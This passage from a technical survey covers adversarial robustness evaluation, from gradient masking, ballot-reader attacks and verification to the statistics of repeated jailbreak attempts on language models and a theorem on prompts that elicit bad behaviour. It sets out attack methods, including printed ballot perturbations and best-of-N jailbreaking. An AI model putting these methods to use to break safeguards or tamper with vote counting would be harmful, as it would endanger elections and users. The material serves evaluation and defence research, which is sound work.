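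This remedy failed against Defense-GAN, which tries to replace each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found generated images that were close to the originals but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect replacement step would have left these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN's altered them, and the attack failed. They then used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN was the only defence in their study that they broke only partly.

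### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, another defence they examined, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6). Raising the value to 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a 1.

The defence's inventors attacked it with a version of PGD adapted to these codes. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, they reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training. But they also reported that adversarial images computed on a different network, without using the defended network's gradients, lowered the 80% to 67%. A white-box attack should lower accuracy at least that much, so this result suggested that their PGD attack was too weak.

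Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass. In the backward pass, they replaced each digit's sudden jump with a gradual slope:

$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/10,\; 0),\; 1)$$

For a value of 0.66, the first six digits now have a slope of 1 and the other four a slope of 0, so the attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower the value. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against the weaker attack.

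Rounding still causes the same problem in quantized networks, which use coarser numbers to save memory (*Securing LLMs in the Wild*, 2026). An attacker can avoid it by computing the attack on a full-precision copy and then applying it to the quantized network. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports a newer case in which evaluators computed incorrect gradients through defences that purify images with diffusion models. It also notes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

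### Zero gradients in ballot readers

Gradients can also vanish in networks that have no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six kinds of model to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attacker they considered was a dishonest printing company that prints faint patterns in the empty bubbles so that the counting machine reads them as filled.

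Some of the models were trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. Others were also trained on about 424,000 computer-generated "swatches", which were about as dark as the faintest marks a scanner counts. The attacks always started from clear bubbles, 500 filled and 500 blank.

The trouble began in the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the two raw scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ into probabilities:

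$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}}$$

For one swatch labelled as a mark, the network ResNet-20 gave scores of 49.218 and −48.582, so the second probability should be about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The usual 32-bit format holds numbers at full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$, so the computer rounded the second probability to 0 and the first to exactly 1.

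The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the two scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here that is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the gradient with respect to every pixel is also zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged. The next iteration computes the same zeros, so neither a larger budget nor more iterations would help.

Another swatch that looked much the same had scores of 18.516 and −18.059. Its second probability was about $10^{-16}$, not zero, so the gradient wasn't zero either. PGD ignores the gradient's size, so it could still take a full step. A random start can sometimes move an image to a place where the gradient isn't zero, but Mahmood and colleagues point out that zero gradients were so common that the attack could get stuck again.

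On the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, PGD still left 16.6% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker submit any image. Accuracy was exactly the same at every smaller budget tested, down to 4/255. In a separate check on this network, 179 of 1,000 clear bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, so most of the images the network still classified correctly were probably ones that PGD never changed.

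Auto-PGD also failed when it used cross-entropy. Mahmood and colleagues repaired it by switching to a loss based on the difference between the two raw scores. The gradient of that difference is always 1 for one score and −1 for the other, however confident the network is. (They adapted the loss from AutoAttack, which divides by a second difference that needs at least three classes, so they dropped the division.) These are the accuracies that Auto-PGD left with each loss:

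| Network | Loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Score difference | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
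| | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

With the new loss, the unbounded attack succeeded on every image for all six kinds of model. So the rule that an unbounded attack must succeed held in this case, and the earlier failures came from a flaw in the attack.

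The rule is less useful for judging results at small budgets. On VGG-16, the cross-entropy attack failed on 45.3% of images at 255/255, but its results from 8/255 to 64/255 almost matched the repaired attack's. On the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, the results at small budgets were badly wrong. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had the most suspicious results, with 100% accuracy at every budget, yet the repaired attack also left accuracy at 100% at 8/255. A failed unbounded attack is therefore a reason to recheck the other results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

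The small network shows why an evaluator shouldn't be satisfied when an attack reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing. The cross-entropy attack stopped at 50%, which is what random guessing achieves with two equally common classes. But the attack had turned the blank bubbles into marks and got stuck on the filled ones, and the repaired attack reduced accuracy to 0% at 32/255.

VGG-16's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 45.3% when the budget grew, which can't happen with a perfect attack. Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget, so with a very large budget that step may move the image past the nearest misclassified images to a point where the gradient is zero.

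An attack can change an election result without a high success rate. Mahmood and colleagues imagine a race in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank and the leading candidate is ahead by 41.5% to 39.5%. If every ballot carries an altered bubble for the other candidate and the machine misreads one in ten as marked, that candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. The leader loses about 1.2 points, assuming that 30% of the leader's voters whose ballots are misread as having two marks submit them anyway. The other candidate then wins by 40.7% to 40.3%, though the model still has 90% accuracy under attack.

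They also printed the altered blank bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. Before printing, at a budget of 16/255, which they judged unnoticeable on paper, the attack had made all six models misclassify every blank bubble. After printing, a linear model still misclassified all of them, and a vision transformer called CaiT misclassified 86.4%. The small network and VGG-16 classified every one correctly. They had computed the attack without accounting for the printer, the scanner or a noise-removing network that they added before the classifier, so an attack that accounts for these might do better.

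### Planting an error for the attack to find

An evaluator can test an attack at a small budget by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. This is the idea of the binarization test, which Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed as a kind of unit test for attacks. For each test image, it works as follows:

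1. Make a set of slightly altered copies of the image, well inside the budget ε, and include the original. Make a second set of copies that lie exactly ε away.
2. Run both sets through the defended network, but stop before its last layer and record the features it computes.
3. Train a new last layer to label the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
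4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the original image. Every outer copy is a successful input within the budget, so an attack that finds nothing has missed one.
5. Try about as many random images within the budget as the attack tried, to see how easy the test is.

The score is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. Most of the network stays the same, so anything in the unchanged layers that hampers the attack on the original model should also hamper it on the modified one.

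Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. All 13 evaluations were flawed, and 11 failed the test. Sarkar and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 60.15% for their defence, but the attack they used scored only 0.04 on the test. The cause was an error in the evaluation code that let the network's normalisation layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, so the model kept changing. Freezing these layers and taking 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and cut the robust accuracy to 1% or less. Zimmermann and colleagues made both changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra steps.

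Defences that reject suspicious images need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the inverted version the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. The evaluation of one such defence, by Yang and colleagues, scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions because its attack ignored the detector. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

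Two flawed evaluations passed the test, results that Zimmermann and colleagues call false positives. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack tried to change the label that the model had predicted instead of moving away from the true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake, because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy, because random guesses alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

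The test can also fail an attack that is good enough to break a defence. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95, even though they greatly reduced the defences' robust accuracy. A low score means a stronger attack probably exists, but the results so far are still useful.

The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples. On one defence, two weaker attacks, which had reduced the model's accuracy to 32.32% and 8.16%, scored lower as the test got harder. A stronger attack, which had reduced accuracy to 0.71%, kept a perfect score. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

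### Indicators of attack failure

The binarization test can show that an attack is weak, but the evaluator still has to find the cause. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six faults that a program can detect while running an attack:

| Indicator | What the program checks | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Use BPDA |
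| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The last image fails, but an earlier one on the path succeeded | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
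| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no budget fails | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks before the main attack because they need only a few images, and running the attack on useless gradients would waste computation. The next three checks come after the main attack. If none of them reveals a fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unbounded attack.

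Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on nine models, with 100 images for each. Seven were defences with doubtful evaluations. On defensive distillation, the gradients were unavailable because, as in the ballot readers, the softmax was so confident that its gradient disappeared. The unbounded attack therefore failed on all ten images they tried. Attacking the raw scores instead cut accuracy from 95% to 1%. On another defence, which makes the loss jump around unpredictably, four of the six indicators were triggered. Averaging gradients, keeping the best image and taking more steps cut accuracy from 67% to 9%, but the unbounded attack still failed on two images out of ten, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower.

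The other two models were an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and Pintor and colleagues considered their evaluations sound. PGD reduced the first model's accuracy to 0% and the second's to 48%, and neither evaluation triggered any indicator. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't trigger the indicators by itself.

The unbounded attack alone would have missed some of the faults. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Its inventors tested it with an attack computed on a network without the compression, and it kept 74% accuracy. The unbounded check found nothing wrong, but the transfer check flagged 78% of the images. An attack that took account of the compression reduced the defence's accuracy to about 1%.

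The best loss also varied between models. Against a defence that can reject images, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with AutoAttack's loss. The defence's scores for different classes were often almost equal, so the divisor in AutoAttack's loss came close to zero. Cross-entropy worked better here, but switching from it to score differences fixed the ballot attack, so an evaluator should try both.

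Another way to check a gradient is to compare it with the measured slope of the loss. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, does this by moving each image a small distance η both ways along a random direction $v$ and calculating

$$\frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}$$

The measured slope and the gradient typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge. *DRIFT* concludes that the defence doesn't mask its gradients. Comparing the two is a good way to catch wrong gradients, but an attack that follows a correct gradient can still get stuck. The separate check on the gradient's size is also needed, because in a ballot reader with probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, the measured slope and the gradient would both be zero and would agree perfectly.

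A stronger attack may still succeed even when none of the indicators is triggered. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can rule out known bugs but can't show that a program is free of bugs.

### What exact verification can settle

A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. An incomplete verifier computes a region that contains every output an attacker could produce, along with some that no attacker could. If every output in that region has the right label, the image is safe. If some have the wrong label, the result is inconclusive, because an attacker may not be able to produce them. A complete verifier uses the exact set of outputs, so with enough time it either proves that the image is safe or finds an adversarial example.

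Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier for ReLU networks. They wrote the network as a list of linear conditions, plus some variables that must be either 0 or 1. Suppose the input $x$ to a ReLU unit lies between −2 and 3. Its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq x, \quad y \leq 3a, \quad y \leq x + 2(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

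If $a$ = 0, these conditions force $y$ to be 0, and if $a$ = 1, they force $y$ to equal $x$. Standard software can then search for an input that meets all the conditions and gets a wrong label.

Each such variable could double the work, but most units don't need one because they stay on or stay off under every perturbation within a small budget. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, only about 121 could switch for a typical image. The verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, and about ten hours for the whole test set on eight processor cores.

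They compared the verifier's answers with the errors that PGD found. Each row below is a network of the same design trained for a different $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the verifier reached an answer for every image. The last column is calculated from the others and covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Budget | Error, no attack | Error found by PGD | True error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
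|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points at a budget of 0.1, but by almost ten at 0.4. The networks also differed between budgets, so the budget may not explain the whole trend. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss an error when the nearest one was only just within the budget.

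Failing to get a certificate is weak evidence that a model is vulnerable. In one comparison on small networks, the best incomplete verifier certified less than half of the true distance to the nearest error. A complete verifier can also run out of time. On an adversarially trained network of the same design as those in the table, the verifier could show only that the true error was between 4.21% and 7.21%.

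Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven entered in 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists the networks they had to check. These networks include image classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, usually with a limit of 100 seconds per image, and VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values.

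Participating teams and outside groups proposed these problems, and the tools may not solve them all. The vision transformers in the competition show how far verification still is from ordinary practice. They have only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The set leaves out images on which 100-step PGD with 1,000 restarts succeeds and images that a simple verifier can easily certify.

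Even an exact answer can depend on rounding, because many verifiers assume perfect arithmetic while real networks run on numbers of limited precision. An image very close to the decision boundary can get different labels on different computers. In 2026, the organisers therefore ran every reported adversarial example on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the example still got its points, but the example didn't count as disproving another tool's certificate.

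### A procedure for diagnosing a shortfall

An evaluator whose unbounded attack has fallen short can work through these steps in order:

1. Check the rules of the test. Make sure that the attacker may submit any valid input, that the original label remains the correct one, and that the score treats refusals as intended.
2. Submit test images from other classes. If the model returns a different label, the search is at fault. If it never does, look for a reason in the model's design, such as a constant output or features that the attacker can't change.
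3. Inspect the gradients on a few images. If they are zero, try the raw scores or BPDA. If they vary from run to run, average them.
4. Check that the steps can cross the permitted region, that extra iterations and restarts no longer help, and that the code keeps any successful image it finds.
5. Try a different loss and an attack that needs no gradients, and make sure that the attack covers every part of the defence.
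6. Once the unbounded attack succeeds on every image, repeat the evaluation at the budget that matters and run the binarization test there.
7. If the network is small enough, run a complete verifier on the images that survive. Report an image as proven robust only if it has a certificate, and list the rest as unresolved.

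## Whether repeated attempts on a language model always succeed

An unbounded attack on an image classifier usually succeeds because the attacker can swap the image for one that the model labels differently. Swapping the request doesn't work on a language model, because the attack succeeds only if the reply contains what the attacker wanted. Someone who wants instructions for a crime gains nothing by asking for a cake recipe. Unlimited attempts will succeed on a request only if each attempt has some chance of getting a harmful reply. For the hardest requests, experiments can't easily show whether that chance is zero or just very small.

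### What replaces the perturbation budget

A jailbreaker starts with a request that the model refuses and can change every word of it. Any prompt that fits in the model's context window is a valid input, so a jailbreak has no perturbation budget and is an unbounded attack in the sense used so far.

Prompt length and the number of attempts, $N$, still limit the attacker. The length determines how many prompts exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the attacker can try at most $N$ of them.

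The closest thing to ε is the strength of random changes to a prompt. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) added random noise to prompts for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. At the weakest setting, a typical request had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. Doubling the noise raised this to 4.5%, but stronger noise didn't raise it further because it destroyed too much of the request and made the replies incoherent. Noise strength therefore differs from ε, since more noise doesn't always help the attacker and a perfect attacker is never worse off with a larger ε.

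### The success rate after N attempts

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. As with random restarts, at least one of $N$ attempts then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Requests differ in how hard they are, so the overall success rate is an average over requests:

$$\text{success rate after } N \text{ attempts} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1-p)^N\right]$$

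If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is above zero, this chance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so the attacker eventually succeeds. When $p$ is zero, every attempt fails. The success rate across requests therefore approaches the share of requests for which $p$ is above zero.

Suppose each attempt on a model succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.01 for half the requests and $p$ = 0 for the other half. After 100 attempts per request, the success rate is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.99^{100})$, or about 32%. After 500 attempts it is 49.7%, and it never exceeds 50%. If every request to a second model had $p$ = 0.005, the success rate would be 39% after 100 attempts and would keep rising towards 100%. Both models have a success rate of 0.5% on the first attempt, so testing each request once wouldn't reveal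 the difference.

Even many failed attempts can't prove that $p$ is zero. If a request has $p$ = 0.001, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. If 10,000 attempts in a row fail, $p$ could still be as high as 0.0003 (at 95% confidence). At that value, an attacker who made a million attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The formula also assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw. Suppose half of all possible wordings of a request work 10% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who tries 20 wordings once each succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. One who tries a single wording 20 times succeeds only 44% of the time, because the wording may be one that never works. Biroli proves that, for the same number of replies, new wordings are always at least as good as repeats. The assumption also fails when a company blocks users after several suspicious requests,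 because blocked users can't make more attempts.

### Why the remaining failures can shrink slowly

For a single request, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail decreases exponentially with $N$. The average of this chance over many requests can decrease much more slowly, because attacks succeed on the easy requests first and the hard ones remain.

A common way to model this is to assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ control how many requests are hard and how many are easy. To find the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts, we multiply the density by $(1-p)^N$ and integrate. Multiplying only changes the second exponent from $b-1$ to $b+N-1$, so the answer is a ratio of two known integrals:

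$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N\right] = \frac{B(a,\, b+N)}{B(a, b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and the approximation holds for large $N$. The share of failures therefore shrinks as a power of $N$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, every value of $p$ is equally likely and the share is exactly $1/(N+1)$, which is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000.

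The power law appears because the requests that still fail after $N$ attempts are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests is roughly proportional to $(1/N)^a$. A small $a$ means that many requests are very hard. Making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth of the failures when $a = 1$, but 43% of them when $a = 0.37$.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

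Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this result to predict the success of long attacks from short ones, with a method they call SABER. They tested 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark on all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models and two judge models. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them accurate success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. They then tried to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request.

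The formula can give wrong predictions for hard requests if $p$ is simply each request's measured success rate over the 100 attempts. A request with a true $p$ of 0.003 has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The estimate of $p$ is then zero, and the formula predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

SABER fits a Beta distribution to all the requests together, so requests with no successes can still have small positive values of $p$. It then extends the measured failure rate from $n$ attempts to $N$:

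$$\text{failures after } N = \text{failures after } n \times \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

If 100 attempts all fail on 20% of requests and $a$ is 0.37, 1,000 attempts should all fail on about 8.5%. Across the 12 combinations, SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, SABER predicted a success rate of 88.9% and the obvious method 65.4%, while the true rate was 88.0%. SABER's largest error was about six points.

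The ranking of the attacks also changed as $N$ grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th. Two attacks' success curves can therefore cross, just as two models' robust accuracy curves can.

The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. They note that SABER's remaining errors are mostly underestimates, and their results for GPT-4.1-mini suggest a reason. In all six combinations with that model, the failure rate fell faster between 200 and 1,000 attempts than the fitted value of $a$ implies. In one, $a$ was 0.37, but the failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.4%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.51.

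We can't use SABER to test whether repeated attempts always succeed, because its assumptions already imply that they do. Under its Beta distribution, no request has $p$ exactly equal to zero, so the predicted success rate always tends to 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable, for example because a filter always blocks the reply. The success rate then levels off at $1 - \pi$.

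A ceiling on the success rate can be hard to distinguish from slow growth. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 75% of requests after 1,000 attempts, with a fitted $a$ of 0.16. If the power law continued to hold, the attack would need about 22 million attempts per request to reach 95%.

### Power laws and exponential curves

What happens at large $N$ depends on the hardest requests, as Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show with a more general formula. Let $e^{-\mu}$ be the highest chance of a safe reply that any request approaches, and suppose that the share of requests within a small relative distance $s$ of that value is proportional to $s^{\nu}$. Then

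$$\text{failures after } N \approx C\, N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Different values of μ and ν give three kinds of curve:

| The hardest requests | Failures at large $N$ |
|---|---|
| Some have $p$ = 0 (μ = 0, ν = 0) | Level off at the share of such requests |
| $p$ gets arbitrarily close to 0 but is never 0 (μ = 0, ν > 0) | Shrink as a power of $N$ |
| $p$ never falls below some positive minimum (μ > 0) | Shrink exponentially |

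The exponential case is far worse for the defender. If each attempt at every request has a chance $p$ of at least 0.01 of succeeding, then on average 1,000 attempts will all fail for at most about 0.004% of requests.

Halder and colleagues tested several open models with and without adversarial text added to the request. Without the added text, the attacker's failure rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, $N$. Adding it made the failure rate fall exponentially for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but a stronger model from OpenAI stayed close to a power law. Halder and colleagues explain the exponential fall by proposing that a strong enough attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of a harmful reply.

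Biroli disputes both the power law and the change to exponential growth. Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without settling. Biroli's model assumes that the logarithm of $p$ is roughly normally distributed across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does. Biroli fitted both distributions to at most 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. On two Qwen models, Biroli's estimate of the share of surviving requests was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2.0 for the Beta distribution. The faster-than-predicted fall in Feng and colleagues' own data is also consistent with Biroli's model.

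Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the size of the test set. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, the average follows that request's own exponential, whatever the pattern among all possible requests. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the curve became exponential later for larger subsets.

This offers a simpler explanation of Halder and colleagues' result, though it doesn't prove that the result is an artefact. An attack that makes every request easier also succeeds sooner on the hardest one, so the exponential part would appear at smaller values of $N$. Testing the same attack on a much larger set of requests would help decide between the two explanations.

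### Whether a ceiling describes the model or the attack

Also in March 2026, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted curves that level off. They compared four types of attack by the computation each used, and described the results with a saturating exponential, a curve of the general form

$$\text{success} = A\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

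where $C$ is the computation spent, $C_0$ determines how fast the curve rises and $A$ is the ceiling.

The earlier example, with half the requests at $p$ = 0.01 and half at $p$ = 0, has exactly this shape, with the number of attempts in place of computation and a ceiling of 0.5. Repeated attempts give a saturating exponential when all the vulnerable requests are about equally hard. If their difficulty varies, the success rate keeps rising slowly after attacks on the easy ones have succeeded, and a curve fitted to a short run can show a false ceiling.

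Even if an attack's success rate does level off below 100%, the limit may come from the attack rather than the model. After 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues' three attacks had succeeded on 75.2%, 92.6% and 99.97% of the same requests, according to the same judge. If the first attack's success rate levelled off at 80%, that couldn't be the model's limit, because the other two attacks exceeded it.

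Wang and colleagues also found that success depended on the type of attack and the request. Attacks that rewrite the prompt tended to use computation more efficiently than those that optimise it numerically, and misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, attack and set of requests. To estimate the model's own limit, an evaluator could count the requests on which at least one known attack has succeeded, but a new attack might raise that number.

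Some limits come from the model itself. A model that never learned how to make a particular poison can't give correct instructions, whatever the prompt, though it may give wrong ones that look convincing.

### Whether a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt always exists. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

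$$P = w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}$$

The weight $w$ is the bad generator's share before the model has read any prompt. Safety training can make it tiny, but the theorem assumes it is above zero.

A sentence in the prompt raises the bad generator's weight if it is more likely under that generator than under the good one, just as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. The theorem assumes that the two generators stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence written by the bad generator raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some amount $d$ on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and the bad generator's weight approaches one.

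To state the result, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad generator's average score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + t$, for any tolerance $t$ above zero, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{t} + \log 4\right)$$

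Suppose $w$ is one in a billion, $d$ is 5 and $t$ is 0.01. The formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making $w$ a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences. Safety training therefore lengthens the required prompt only slowly. A limit on prompt length would have to be very strict to prevent the attack.

Defenders can also have the model write $n$ replies and return the best one, but this adds only $(\log n)/d$ sentences to the prompt length an attack requires. Starting every conversation with instructions to behave well adds more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions.

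Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 models, using separately trained models as stand-ins for the two generators. For one chat model, they predicted from the estimated values that about three sentences would be enough, close to the experimental result. The behaviours they tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness, so the experiments don't show that the method would produce dangerous technical instructions. The score also covers only the next sentence, while useful instructions would need many sentences.

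According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem requires more than that. A model might produce a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever it has just read. This behaviour has a positive probability, but the theorem's assumptions fail because earlier text never affects what the model writes next. No prompt could make the sentence more likely, but repeated attempts would still work, since three million would have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

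### Sampling that removes rare tokens

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token according to a list of probabilities. The usual formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero, so in principle every reply can follow every prompt. That would make $p$ positive for every request that has a possible harmful reply, so unlimited attempts would always succeed.

This argument has little practical value. If a harmful reply has 100 tokens and each has a probability of one in a million, the chance of getting it in one attempt is $10^{-600}$. No attacker could make enough attempts. Rounding can also make the argument fail by turning a tiny probability into exactly zero, as in the ballot readers.

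Many systems deliberately remove rare tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, and then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose four possible first tokens have probabilities of 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, and the threshold is 95%. The system keeps the first two and sets the probabilities of the others to zero. If every harmful reply starts with the fourth token, 1,000 attempts with ordinary sampling would have a 99.3% chance of producing that token at least once. Nucleus sampling would never produce it, so no number of attempts with this prompt would produce a harmful reply.

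A different prompt can make the missing token likely. Wolf and colleagues note that their prompts also work with nucleus sampling and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. By the end of such a prompt, the bad generator has almost all the weight, so its usual words are the model's most likely ones. Removing rare tokens prevents harmful replies that would come from luck, but not those the prompt has made likely. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always gets the same reply, so every new attempt needs a new prompt.

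### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Even if a successful prompt exists, the attacker still has to find it. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) reports how success depended on the attacker's ability in tests of more than 500 pairs of language models, with one model acting as a human-like attacker and the other as the target. With up to 25 attempts per request, the success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The trend followed an S-shaped curve, though four models didn't fit it.

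The drop is consistent with both the theorem and the repeated-attempt formula. If $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the success rate after 25 attempts falls from 93% to 2.5%. After 5,000 attempts, it would be above 99% for either value of $p$. A test with 25 attempts can't show whether $p$ has become zero or merely small.

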